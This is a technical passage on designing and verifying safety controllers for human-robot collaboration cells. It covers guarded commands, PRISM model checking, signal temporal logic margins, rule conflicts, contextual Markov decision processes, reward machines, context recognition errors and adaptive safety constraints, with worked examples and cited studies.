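Gleirscher and Calinescu represent each cause as a *risk factor*, a small diagram of phases with permitted moves between them. HC starts *inactive*. It becomes *active* when the sensor detects the operator near the welder, *mitigated* once the controller has responded and the danger has passed, and inactive again when work resumes. The diagram also has an accident phase, which the cell can reach if the sensor misses the operator or the controller responds too late.

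The model contains two versions of the condition for HC. The first is true when welding is under way and the operator is actually at the welding spot. The second, which the software can check, is true when welding is under way and the range finder reads "close". The model can therefore represent a sensor fault as a moment when the first is true and the second is false.

In the worked example, the response to HC is to switch the cell off and tell the operator to leave. The controller lifts the stop only when the operator has left the whole safeguarded area, not just stepped back from the welder. This way, an operator who leans away for a moment and then leans in again does not meet a moving arm.

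The full model has seven risk factors, including three kinds of accident. With three phases each, these would give 2,187 combinations, but dependencies between the factors leave only 122 to consider.

### Guarded commands and the model checker

The software form of such a rule is a *guarded command*, which consists of a label, a condition (the guard) and a change that may happen only while the guard is true. Simplified, the command that stops the robot is

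[HC_stop] HC = active & mode = normal → mode′ = stopped,

where the prime marks the new value. Other commands describe what the robot, the welder and the operator can do. The robot's command for moving to the bench, for instance, has a guard that lists three permitted safety modes. "Stopped" is not among them, so changing the mode to "stopped" disables the movement. A software tool, which *YAP* (2020) describes, generates the safety controller's commands from the hazard analysis.

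A command can also have several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. In the model, the operator enters the cell in 10% of cases despite knowing that the robot and welder are running, the range finder misses the entry in 5% of cases, and an undetected HC leads to an accident in 20% of cases. In a single pass through these steps, the chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%.

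Together, the commands form a Markov decision process. Each state is one combination of values for all the variables, and the actions available in that state are the commands whose guards are true. Often several commands are available at once, such as two responses to the same hazard. The policy that chooses between them is a lookup table rather than a neural network, so software can examine every entry.

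A *model checker* does this examination. Gleirscher and Calinescu used one called PRISM, which works through every state the model can reach and calculates how likely an accident is. It then finds the policy that is best by a chosen measure, such as the highest productivity or the least nuisance to the operator. A user can also ask for the highest productivity that keeps the risk below a fixed level. The safety controller is the part of the selected policy that responds to hazards.

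### What the synthesised controllers achieved

The full model had 21,670 states, and PRISM took 37 to 51 seconds per policy. Gleirscher and Calinescu then calculated the probability of getting from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident. This probability was 100% from every hazardous state under the policy with the best values for nuisance and effort. It averaged 94% under the policy that used the safety controller most and 72% under the most productive policy. Under both of these policies, it was 0% from at least one hazardous state, which means that an accident was certain from there.

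These figures are hard to interpret because the policy also makes the operator's choices. When PRISM maximises productivity, it may send the operator into danger if that finishes the workpiece sooner. Some of the 100% may likewise come from an operator who happens to behave helpfully. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that high accident freedom therefore does not prove that the safety controller is effective. They also had to guess the probabilities and had not yet run the controller in a cell.

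A follow-up by Gleirscher, Calinescu and six colleagues (2022), *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, addressed part of this by making the operator's choices random and giving the safety controller a turn after every physical action. For a model with HRW, HS and HC, the controller raised average accident freedom from 87% to 97%. The lowest value was 63% with or without the controller, so it did not help in the worst state.

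They also compared different responses to the same hazards. Productivity and risk are in the model's own units, so the values are meaningful only when compared between rows.

| Response at the bench (HRW) | Response in the safeguarded area (HS) | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Power and force limiting | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Power and force limiting | 46.26 | 49 |
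| Power and force limiting | Speed and separation monitoring | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The rule in the second row, which allows contact at the bench, seems to strike the best balance between productivity and risk. It raises productivity by 21% over stopping every time and adds little risk. The rule in the fourth row raises productivity by another 15%, but with more than seven times the risk.

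Gleirscher and colleagues then translated a controller into working code and tested it in a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the real cell. The controller detected and handled the hazards correctly in all 100 tests with one operator, whose waiting times varied at random. In a further test, one operator reached across the bench while another walked up to the welder. The controller responded to the first operator, but it left the welder running beside the second and did not tell that operator to leave.

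The condition caused this failure. The model was based on a single operator, who could not be at the bench and the welder at the same time, so the software's condition for HC required HRW to be inactive. As a result, the software switched off the rule that protects people at the welder whenever somebody was at the bench. Assuming a single operator would also be dangerous in the example cell, where the worker at the bench and the colleague on the walkway are often there together.

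*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to an arm on a mobile base, which can stop, slow down or take a detour when the operator is in the way. In the model, stopping causes the most delay and no risk, slowing down causes the least delay and the most risk, and a detour lies between the two. The controller chooses among these responses at random, and PRISM took just under an hour to evaluate 456,976 combinations of probabilities. An assessor may find random responses hard to accept, since nobody can predict what the robot will do each time.

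Their simulated test also shows why logs are worth reading closely. According to the log, the operator was beside the robot at 19:46:00, but the first stop request came at 19:46:14. The robot was idle in between, so the delay did no harm. The operator finished work at 19:46:30, and the controller lifted the stop seven seconds later.

### Temporal logic

Guarded commands describe what the software does at each step. An assessor also needs to state what must be true of the robot over a whole run, regardless of how the software works. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such statements. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds it from *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the robot is at a safe distance from a human".

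"Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine these statements in the usual way. Temporal operators then extend them over time:

- G φ means that φ is true always, from now on;
- F φ means that φ is true eventually, at least once;
- φ U ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

The formula G(request → F delivery) means that a delivery eventually follows every request. The order of G and F matters. GF(arm at rack) requires the arm to keep returning to the rack, while FG(arm at rack) requires it to eventually go there and stay permanently.

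"Until" is useful for releases, but the standard definition requires the releasing event to happen eventually. "The robot stays stopped until someone resets it" is false under that definition if nobody ever resets it, even though a robot that stays stopped is no danger to a passer-by. Gleirscher and Calinescu therefore use a weaker "until", which is also true if the reset never happens and the robot stays stopped.

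*Linear temporal logic*, the version with these operators, can express the order of events but not durations or measured quantities. *Signal temporal logic* adds both. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators can have time limits, such as "eventually, within 2 s". *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses signal temporal logic to state limits for large pretrained robot controllers, and *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses it to plan the flight of a drone that works with people.

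The condition and limit of the rule for the example cell can take three forms, where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest person and *v* is the gripper's speed in metres per second.

- **In words:** always, if the distance is at most 1.0 m, then the speed is at most 0.25 m/s.
- **As a guarded command:** [slow] d ≤ 1.0 & cap > 0.25 → cap′ = 0.25
- **In signal temporal logic:** G(d ≤ 1.0 → v ≤ 0.25)

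The command and the formula differ because the command changes a stored speed cap, which takes almost no time, whereas the formula applies to the arm's actual speed. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, the arm needs 0.33 s to slow from 1.0 to 0.25 m/s. If the arm and the colleague are heading towards each other, they get 76 cm closer in that time, so the arm must begin to slow when she is 1.76 m away to satisfy the formula.

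A designer might prefer to give the arm 0.4 s to slow down. A good wording for this is "always, if the distance has been at most 1.0 m for the last 0.4 s, then the speed is at most 0.25 m/s". The more obvious wording, "always, if the distance is at most 1.0 m, then eventually, within 0.4 s, the speed is at most 0.25 m/s", is worse because an arm could satisfy it by slowing to 0.25 m/s for an instant every 0.4 s and moving much faster in between. The release needs its own formula, which requires that whenever the software lifts the limit, the distance has been more than 1.2 m throughout the last second.

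Mistakes like the dipping arm are easy to miss in a formula. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret such specifications. It seems sensible to keep a plain-language version next to the formula and to check both against a few recorded runs, including some that should fail.

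### Measuring how well a run satisfies the rule

Signal temporal logic can also give a number for how far a run is from breaking a rule. Its usual name is *robustness*, but "margin" is clearer here. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. Tumova and colleagues give the steps for calculating it:

- a comparison such as v ≤ 0.25 has the margin 0.25 − v;
- "not" reverses the sign;
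- "and" takes the smaller margin, and "or" takes the larger;
- "always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"If A, then B" has the same meaning as "not A, or B". The comparison d ≤ 1.0 has the margin 1.0 − d, so its opposite has the margin d − 1.0. At any one moment, the margin of the rule is therefore

max(d − 1.0, 0.25 − v).

The table gives this margin at four moments in an invented run.

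| Distance | Speed | d − 1.0 | 0.25 − v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0.90 m/s | +0.20 | −0.65 | +0.20 |
| 1.1 m | 0.60 m/s | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 m | 0.30 m/s | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 m | 0.20 m/s | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The third moment is a violation, since the person is inside 1.0 m and the arm is 0.05 m/s too fast. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin from any moment, so the margin for the whole run is −0.05 m/s. A run with a hundred such moments would have the same margin, so an assessor should also measure how long each violation lasts.

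The formula compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. An arm moving at 0.50 m/s with a person 0.95 m away has a margin of −0.05, the same as the third moment in the table. If the designer enters the distance in centimetres instead, the margin for 0.50 m/s becomes −0.25, while the one for 0.30 m/s remains −0.05. The same motion at 0.50 m/s then counts as a violation five times as large as the one at 0.30 m/s.

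The designer can fix this by dividing each part by a scale before comparing them. Suppose the designer considers 10 cm of distance as important as 0.05 m/s of speed. The margin at 0.8 m and 0.30 m/s is then max(−2, −1) = −1, and at 0.95 m and 0.50 m/s it is max(−0.5, −5) = −0.5. The units no longer matter, but an arm at twice the speed limit now gets the milder score because the person is only 5 cm inside the boundary. To rank violations by severity, it may be better to measure only the excess speed while the condition is true.

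### Rules satisfied by a false condition

At 1.2 m and 0.90 m/s, the margin of +0.20 comes entirely from the distance. The arm is moving at more than three times the speed limit, and the run satisfies the rule only because the limit does not apply at that distance. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of a rule that every request must be acknowledged, which a system satisfies if it never receives a request. They describe vacuous satisfaction as a serious practical problem because it misleads people into thinking a system is correct.

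Suppose that the example cell logs 1,000 deliveries, and that nobody comes within 1.0 m in 970 of them. If the arm ignores the rule every time somebody does come close, it still satisfies the rule in 97% of deliveries. The relevant result is 0 out of 30. (A learner that receives a reward for a large margin could also learn to keep the condition false.)

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) proposes checking for this automatically with a second formula that is true only for runs where the condition never occurs. For the rule in the example cell, that formula would be G(d > 1.0). A run that satisfies it provides no evidence about the speed limit, so the assessor should not count that run. Gleirscher and Calinescu run a related check before they select a controller, requiring PRISM to confirm that each hazard can occur in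 the model.

The software can also treat a condition as false when it is true in the cell. If a box blocks the camera and the software keeps the last distance it measured, 3 m, the formula remains satisfied while the colleague walks up to the arm. The second operator in the welding cell faced a similar problem, because the software's condition for HC was false while someone was standing at the welder. The default in the first table deals with the blocked camera if the software detects that the readings have stopped. It would not have helped the second operator. Detecting that error requires tests that compare the software's condition with an independent record of where people are.

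### When two rules conflict

Suppose one rule in the example cell makes the gripper back away at 0.10 m/s or more whenever a person is within 30 cm. Another rule limits the gripper to 0.02 m/s while the worker's hand is on the part, so that she can take hold of it. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but during a handover both conditions are true and no speed satisfies both rules.

With a *fixed priority*, the designer ranks the rules in advance. The software first minimises violations of the top rule and uses lower rules only to choose among the actions that remain. If holding steady ranks first, the gripper moves back at 0.02 m/s, the fastest speed this rule permits. If retreating ranks first, the gripper pulls the part out of her hand at 0.10 m/s. The result is easy to predict and explain, but even a trivial violation of the top rule outweighs a large violation of the next.

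Halder and colleagues, who work on self-driving cars, soften this by rounding violations into steps, so that differences within a step count as ties. They then combine the steps into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal, for example, a violation of 3 steps for the top rule and 7 for the next becomes 37, which is better than 4 and 0, or 40. Ordinary optimisation software can then handle the whole ranking at once.

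With a *weighted violation*, the software multiplies each violation by a weight and minimises the sum. For a speed *v* between 0.02 and 0.10 m/s and weights w_r for retreating and w_h for holding, the sum is

w_r(0.10 − v) + w_h(v − 0.02).

The best speed is 0.02 m/s if w_h is slightly larger than w_r and 0.10 m/s if it is slightly smaller, so a small change to a weight can switch the arm between these speeds. Squaring the violations removes the jump, but with equal weights the best speed is then 0.06 m/s, which breaks both rules and tugs at the part. Halder and colleagues add that weights are laborious to tune because they depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret, and often need the violations to be on a common scale.

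Under the *strictest limit*, the software applies whichever limit restricts the robot most. This works well when all the limits are upper limits on the same quantity. According to *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), speed and separation monitoring restricts the robot's maximum speed, as does power and force limiting, so the software can take the lower value. The welding cell's designers rank its safety modes by risk, and its controller similarly keeps the current mode if a new hazard calls for a less restrictive one.

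Applying the strictest limit cannot settle the conflict at the handover, because the retreat rule sets a minimum speed. But the designer can rewrite that rule as "do not move towards the person", so that a gripper at rest satisfies both rules. Rewriting rules as upper limits is probably the best first step for any conflict, with a fixed priority for those that remain. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list in advance every conflict that could arise on the road. A robot cell has far fewer situations, so an integrator can realistically look for conflicts before the robot starts work.

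Even among upper limits, the strictest one is sometimes wrong. The separation rule would stop the gripper 36 cm from the worker's hand, so the handover rule has to replace it, but only for the worker. With a blunt part and a 4 kg arm, the worker's limit is then 0.49 m/s. The separation rule still applies to the colleague. If she is 80 cm away, her limit is 0.65 m/s, so the arm may move at 0.49 m/s. At 50 cm, her limit of 0.23 m/s applies, and if she is within 36 cm, the arm stops, even if the worker is still reaching for the part.

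## Giving the learned controller the context, in time

When the worker and the colleague are both at the bench in the example cell, the arm's speed limit can change several times within a few seconds. A safety filter can enforce each limit whatever the learned controller does. But if the controller has no information about which limit applies, it will keep outputting actions that the filter has to block, and the arm will repeatedly stop and start.

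### Two situations with the same observation

If the policy receives only the position of the nearest hand, the worker reaching for a part and the colleague leaning on the bench can produce the same observation, although the arm should continue in the first case and stop in the second.

The policy then continues with the same probability *p* in both cases, so *p* is both the share of handovers in which the arm correctly continues and the share of encounters with the colleague in which it breaks the rule. If the integrator accepts a violation in 1 of 100 such encounters, the arm will continue in only 1 of 100 handovers.

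*When to ASK* (2026), a paper on when a reinforcement learner should consult a language model, expresses this with a function φ that maps the state *s* and context *c* to the observation. If φ(s, c) = φ(s′, c′) for two different contexts, the policy cannot always distinguish them.

A network with a memory of earlier observations can do somewhat better, because the two hands may have moved differently before they arrived. But *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that different intentions can produce similar motions, and different people do the same task differently.

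Some learned policies also fail when the camera image contains the necessary cue. In *HRIBench* (2026), policies frequently continued their original plan after a person had intruded. *HABIT* (2026) reports that policies often began their next step before the person had finished hers. Training two large robot models on demonstrations that included people, instead of robot-only ones, substantially reduced collisions. A policy therefore needs the context in its observation and training in which the context affects what the policy should do.

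### Context variables and the contextual decision process

The simplest remedy is to add context variables to the observation. In the example cell, these could be 1-or-0 flags for "handover in progress" and "knife in gripper", plus separate distances to the worker and the colleague. The policy changes from π(a | s) to π(a | s, c), so the two situations at the bench now have different inputs. The network can reuse what it learns about moving the arm across contexts. A tester can also change one variable in a recorded situation and check whether the action changes.

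Adding the active speed limit as another input may help. If the integrator later lowers the handover limit from 0.49 to 0.40 m/s, a policy trained with a range of limits should be able to follow the new one without retraining.

The mathematical frame for this is the *contextual Markov decision process*. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function M that assigns an ordinary Markov decision process to each context:

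M(c) = (S, A, P_c(s′ | s, a), r_c(s), ρ_c).

All contexts share the same states and actions. The transition probabilities P_c, the reward r_c and the distribution of starting states ρ_c can differ. For a safety rule, the cost of an action can differ too. (Papers abbreviate both contextual and constrained Markov decision processes to CMDP, so it is worth checking which one they mean.)

In this definition, the context stays the same for a whole episode. Hallak and colleagues had website visitors in mind, whose age and device do not change during a visit. When the context is hidden, their method gathers evidence about it and then picks the matching policy. They note that some loss is unavoidable in every episode until the method has identified the context. For a website, the loss is a few badly chosen advertisements. But a robot arm would have to move towards a person before it could tell from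 her reaction whether she wanted the part, so the example cell should measure the context with sensors.

The context in the cell also changes during a delivery, for instance when the colleague appears while the arm is carrying a part. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) extends the definition to cover this. The next context can then depend on the present context, the state and the action:

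c′ ~ P(c′ | c, s, a).

The robot's action can change the context. For example, a worker who sees the arm stop may withdraw her hand, which ends the handover. If the policy receives the current context at every step, the pair (s, c) is a larger state, and standard learning algorithms apply. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) treats the harder case in which the context changes in this way but stays hidden.

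### An automaton for what has already happened

Some rules depend on past events. In the welding cell, the controller could lift one of its limits only after the operator had left the safeguarded area and acknowledged a notification. Five seconds after the acknowledgement, the sensor readings are the same as if the operator had left without acknowledging it.

An *automaton* can store the difference. It has a finite number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. One for the example cell could have three states.

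| Present state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | A person enters the area | Stopped |
| Stopped | The area becomes empty | Waiting |
| Waiting | A person enters the area | Stopped |
| Waiting | Someone presses the acknowledgement button | Running |

Pressing the button in the "stopped" state has no effect, so nobody can restart the arm while standing next to it. The policy receives the automaton's state *u* as another input and becomes π(a | s, u).

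A *reward machine* is an automaton that also gives a reward for each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine holds just enough memory for ordinary learning algorithms to work on tasks whose reward depends on history. An assessor can also read the automaton's transition table, and the safety filter can use the same automaton as the policy.

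According to *Reward Machines* (2020), though, automata cannot count how many times something has happened. They can count only up to a fixed number, and they need a state for each value. At 50 steps a second, a release that requires one clear second would take about 50 extra states. A separate timer that reports "clear for one second" is simpler.

A more serious problem is that errors persist in the automaton's state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. The robot digs at a spot that it rates as 60% likely to hold gold, but the spot holds pyrite. If the software treats the gold as certain, the automaton advances to the wrong state, and every later state is wrong too.

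The software can instead keep a probability for each state of the automaton, but Li and colleagues show that the obvious way of updating these probabilities can also fail badly. Suppose a camera is used to detect presses of the acknowledgement button, and a glove lying near the button makes it report a 5% chance of a press in every frame. If the software treats 50 frames as independent evidence, it calculates a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance that someone has pressed the button. But all 50 frames show the same glove, so the later frames add almost no new evidence.

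Li and colleagues address this by predicting the automaton's state directly from the whole history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) likewise uses probabilities over the machine's states. A wired push button is a much easier way to register an acknowledgement in a factory.

### Rules given as text

A designer can also give the learner the rule itself in ordinary language. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes this as mapping a written rule to a cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses a pretrained language model to infer the costs, so nobody has to program a cost function for each rule. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) adds *credit assignment*, working out how much each step contributed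 to a violation.

Text is attractive where rules change often, because a supervisor could add "do not pass anything over the laptop" without adding an input to the network. But a language model then interprets the sentence, and an assessor would have to test that interpretation for every new wording.

Text usually gives the controller the rule but not the current facts. A policy that receives "you may touch the worker only while she is taking the part" still needs a sensor or a recogniser to detect whether she is taking it. In a cell with six contexts and fixed limits, text therefore adds a source of error and saves little work. Text may be more useful for household robots. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) lists policies that take language as input among the field's emerging directions.

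### A separate policy for each context

If the contexts are few and observable, a designer can train a separate policy for each one. Hallak and colleagues mention the equivalent for models, learning *K* models for *K* contexts. With separate policies, a rare context gets a full training run. The integrator can also retrain the policy for handing over parts without changing the one for carrying the knife, so the old test results for the knife remain valid.

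Training a separate policy for each context duplicates work, since every policy has to learn how to move the same arm. The number of policies also grows quickly, because five yes-or-no variables give 32 combinations.

Switching policies needs particular attention because the arm may already be moving faster than the new context allows. Suppose the carrying policy is moving the arm at 1.0 m/s when "handover in progress" becomes true. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, the arm takes 0.25 s and travels 21 cm before it slows to the handover limit of 0.49 m/s. If the handover policy has only ever started from rest in training, it has not been trained for this situation. The integrator can include starts with the arm already moving in training, or delay the switch until the arm is slow enough. The safety filter must handle the same problem, because the set of safe states shrinks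 at the switch.

The example cell could reasonably combine one policy with context variables for all work with blunt parts, a second policy for the knife, and an automaton for acknowledgements.

### An early framework for collaborative robots

In 2020, El-Shamouty and colleagues argued that safety engineers used excessive protective measures and had to repeat a long and expensive risk assessment whenever a cell's layout changed. They proposed a framework that systematically encodes the task, the safety requirements, and the context in which they apply for a reinforcement learner. It also included one component to explain the learned behaviour and another to verify it, with the aim of moving such behaviour from research laboratories into industry.

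The evaluation was much narrower. In simulation, the learners moved different robots from one point to another without collisions. The rule against collisions is the same in every context, so this result does not show whether a learner would change its behaviour at a handover.

Later work has come closer to real collaboration. Thumm, Trost and Althoff released *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks with people, with a shield to guarantee the people's safety during learning. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm for tasks that require touching a person and made the measured contact force part of the reward. In simulation, the arm succeeded in 87.7% of attempts and broke the safety limit in 0.2%.

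### Sampling the contexts in training

A learner usually maximises its average result over all the contexts it meets. If p(c) is the probability of drawing context *c*, as defined for example in *NASimJax* (2026), a training framework for computer security, the objective is

J(π) = E_{c ~ p(c)} [ E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | c ] ].

With unlimited training and perfect context variables, the best policy for this average would also be the best in each context, however rare. But training is finite, so the learner sees few examples of rare contexts. Suppose that in the example cell the arm carries the knife in 10% of deliveries, the colleague passes in 5%, and the worker reaches past the arm in 1%. If these events are independent, all three coincide in only 5 of 100,000 deliveries.

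The designer can sample rare contexts more often in training. If each of the three facts is true in half of the training deliveries, the combination occurs in 12,500 of 100,000. The average violation rate in training then no longer estimates the rate in the factory, so the designer has to weight each context by its share of factory deliveries. The policy may also become too cautious when the sensors leave some doubt, because it was trained with a colleague present half the time.

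A low average cost can also hide a dangerous context. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) points out that a guarantee on the average lets the policy exceed its cost budget in some contexts.

Training also needs to sample changes of context. Six contexts allow 30 switches from one to another, and each can occur early or late in a movement. If the context stays fixed in every training episode, the policy is never trained on a switch. Training should probably also include context variables that arrive late, flip briefly or have the wrong value, at about the rates the integrator measures in the real cell.

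The network still outputs an action for a combination that never occurred in training, but its training gives no assurance that the action is sensible. The designer can get some idea of how the policy generalises by holding a few combinations out of training and testing the policy on them. Even so, the safety filter should stop the arm in any combination that is not on the integrator's list.

### Missed and false contexts

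A context variable can be wrong in two directions, and one is usually much worse than the other.

| Variable | True in the cell, false in the software | False in the cell, true in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Handover in progress | The arm stops short and the worker waits | The arm may touch someone who does not expect it |
| Colleague near | The arm passes her too fast | The arm slows down for no reason |
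| Knife in gripper | The software treats a blade as a blunt part | The arm delivers parts more slowly than necessary |

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety. A recogniser that is right 99% of the time may still make nearly all its mistakes of the dangerous kind.

*Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through a Multimodal and Hierarchical Framework* (2024) deals with this for a robot that responds to a person's actions. If the software wrongly classifies an action as "no action", the robot stays still and has further chances to recognise it. If the software classifies one action as another, or "no action" as an action, the robot moves to the wrong place. The framework gives each kind of mistake its own sensitivity score and trains the recogniser mainly to avoid the worst mistakes. It also restricts the software's conclusions when confidence is low.

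A designer can calculate how much confidence to require. Let *q* be the probability that a handover is in progress, F the harm from wrongly allowing contact, and M the loss from wrongly refusing it. Allowing contact is the better choice only if (1 − q)F < qM, that is, if

q > F / (F + M).

If wrongly allowing contact is 1,000 times as bad as making the worker wait, *q* has to exceed 0.999. But a neural network's probabilities are often too high, so the integrator has to check them. To show with 95% confidence that the recogniser is wrong in at most 1 of 1,000 such cases, the integrator needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error. Requiring a second sign, such as a foot switch or a pull on the part, would be easier.

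The probability *q* also needs separate thresholds for switching on and off (*hysteresis*), like the 1.0 m and 1.2 m in the earlier speed rule. In the example cell, the handover limits could begin once *q* has been above 0.9995 for 0.2 s and end as soon as it falls below 0.999. Any variable that relaxes a limit should likewise take effect after a delay and end immediately. A variable that tightens a limit, such as "colleague near", should take effect immediately and end after a delay.

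Some systems correct their mistakes afterwards. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a system that tracks the person's and the robot's states to detect when it has misread an intention. Such correction is useful if the robot has started to fetch the wrong part, but too late if the arm has already hit someone.

When the software cannot determine the context, the rule's strict default should apply. The policy needs to receive this default or, preferably, a separate "unknown" value, and it needs to have been trained with that input. Otherwise, the policy may keep trying to complete a handover that the safety filter no longer allows.

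### Rules that become obsolete or change too late

A correct context variable does not help if the rule attached to it is out of date, such as a separation distance calculated for new brakes that have since worn. A rule can also change too late, as when the software correctly recognises a colleague but the arm is already moving too fast to stop in time.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) addresses both problems. It presents LILAC+, a software layer that estimates the present context, forecasts the next ones, and adjusts the safety limits before the context changes. The test task was a simulated car merging onto a motorway, where the context consisted of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise.

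LILAC+ has three mechanisms:

- **Context-based constraints** change the required gaps, the permitted closing speed and the minimum time to collision to suit the present and forecast context.
- **Adaptation-speed constraints** tighten these limits if the context is likely to change faster than the system can adapt.
- **Soft-to-hard constraints** divide the remaining budget for safety costs among the remaining steps, which gives a fixed limit for the next action.

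The second mechanism calculates a ratio ρ, which is the forecast change in context per step divided by the largest recent change from which the layer recovered without an emergency action. If the forecast change is 0.2 per step and the largest such recent change is 0.1, ρ is 2. The limits tighten whenever ρ is above 1.

For the third mechanism, let B be the remaining budget, N the number of remaining steps and R the predicted risk. The cost of the next action may not exceed

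τ = (B / N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)),

where α and β are settings. With an invented budget of 6 for 30 steps, the basic allowance is 0.2. If αR is 0.5, β is 0.5 and ρ is 2, the denominator is 2 and the allowance falls to 0.1. An action has to satisfy all three mechanisms, or the layer replaces it.

The table gives the averages of 30 runs under the strongest changes in context. A violation is a time step in which the car broke a safety limit.

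| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed constraints alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest and earned 8% less reward. That could be a good trade-off near people, but some of the improvement may come from greater caution. A comparison with a stricter fixed rule that also reduced reward by 8% would have shown whether it does.

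The experiment also hardly tests recognition, because the detector reads the traffic density and the other variables directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the method depends on accurate detection, accurate forecasts and the availability of a safe action. The forecasts favour the present context unless recent observations support a change, which keeps the limits steady but could delay a switch to stricter limits.

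In a follow-up from September, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software had to infer the context from the first moments of each simulated drive. It then drew a region around each forecast, large enough that regions of that size around earlier forecasts would have included most of the contexts that followed. An action had to be safe for every context in the region, which the software checked approximately with a few samples. Tomashevskiy compared five versions on the merging task.

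| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint depends on context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| With forecasts, no allowance for their error | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Here the context-dependent rule led to fewer collisions and higher reward than the fixed one, so greater caution cannot explain the whole improvement. Forecasts added little until the software allowed for their errors. Allowing for them cut collisions to about a tenth. For the example cell, this suggests that if the software cannot rule out either "handover" or "colleague passing", it should choose an action that is acceptable in both.

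The full method's minimum distance was only half that of the fixed rule. Passing closer may be acceptable for a car that avoids a collision, but not for a robot that has to keep a protective distance from a person. The context also stayed constant during each drive, so the experiment did not test a context change during a movement.

### How far a person walks while the software decides

In the example cell, each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required separation distance when the arm is at full speed.

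The vision-language model in CORE needs 4.1 s per image, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 6.6 m in that time. In the worst case, the colleague appears just after the camera has taken an image, and the model has to finish processing that image before it spends another 4.1 s on the next one. She can walk 13 m in those 8.2 s, which would take her past the bench and out of the room. Ravichandran and colleagues report that in 3.3% of CORE's simulated runs, the model identified the correct context too late to prevent unsafe behaviour.

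Such a model can still set rules for stationary objects, like a scraper left on the bench, because a restriction that arrives four seconds late is useful for the rest of the shift. But the separation sensors have to keep guarding people, because even if the model answered in 1 s, a person could walk 1.6 m in that time.

Old answers are most dangerous when they relax a limit. "No knife in the gripper" may have been true when the camera took the image, but the arm can pick up a knife before the answer arrives. Each answer should include the time its image was taken and expire after a set period, and a slow model should be able to add restrictions but not relax them.

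The same caution applies to forecasts. If the software predicts that the colleague will reach the bench in two seconds, it can slow the arm now, and a wrong forecast only wastes some time. If it predicts that the worker will take the part, it should wait until she reaches for it before permitting contact.

A recogniser that takes 0.5 s to detect a handover is acceptable at the start, because the arm just waits for the worker. At the end, the same delay could let the arm travel another 25 cm under the handover limit after she has gone. The integrator can avoid this by ending the handover with a faster signal, such as the separation sensor measuring more than 70 cm between the gripper and her hand. At that distance, the separation rule also allows 0.49 m/s, so the arm does not have to brake when the rules change.

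## Turning the rule into reward, cost or a restricted set of actions

A policy learns to act on the context it receives only if the designer builds the rule into its training. The designer can do this in three ways. A penalty in the reward lowers the policy's score for each violation. A separate cost with a budget limits how often the policy may break the rule on average. A restricted set of actions prevents the policy from choosing the forbidden movement.

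### A penalty in the reward

In the example cell, the direct route past the worker's other hand earned 8.5 and the detour earned 7.7. If the designer subtracts a penalty *w* whenever the gripper passes too close to the hand, the direct route earns 8.5 − *w*, and the learner chooses the detour once *w* exceeds 0.8.

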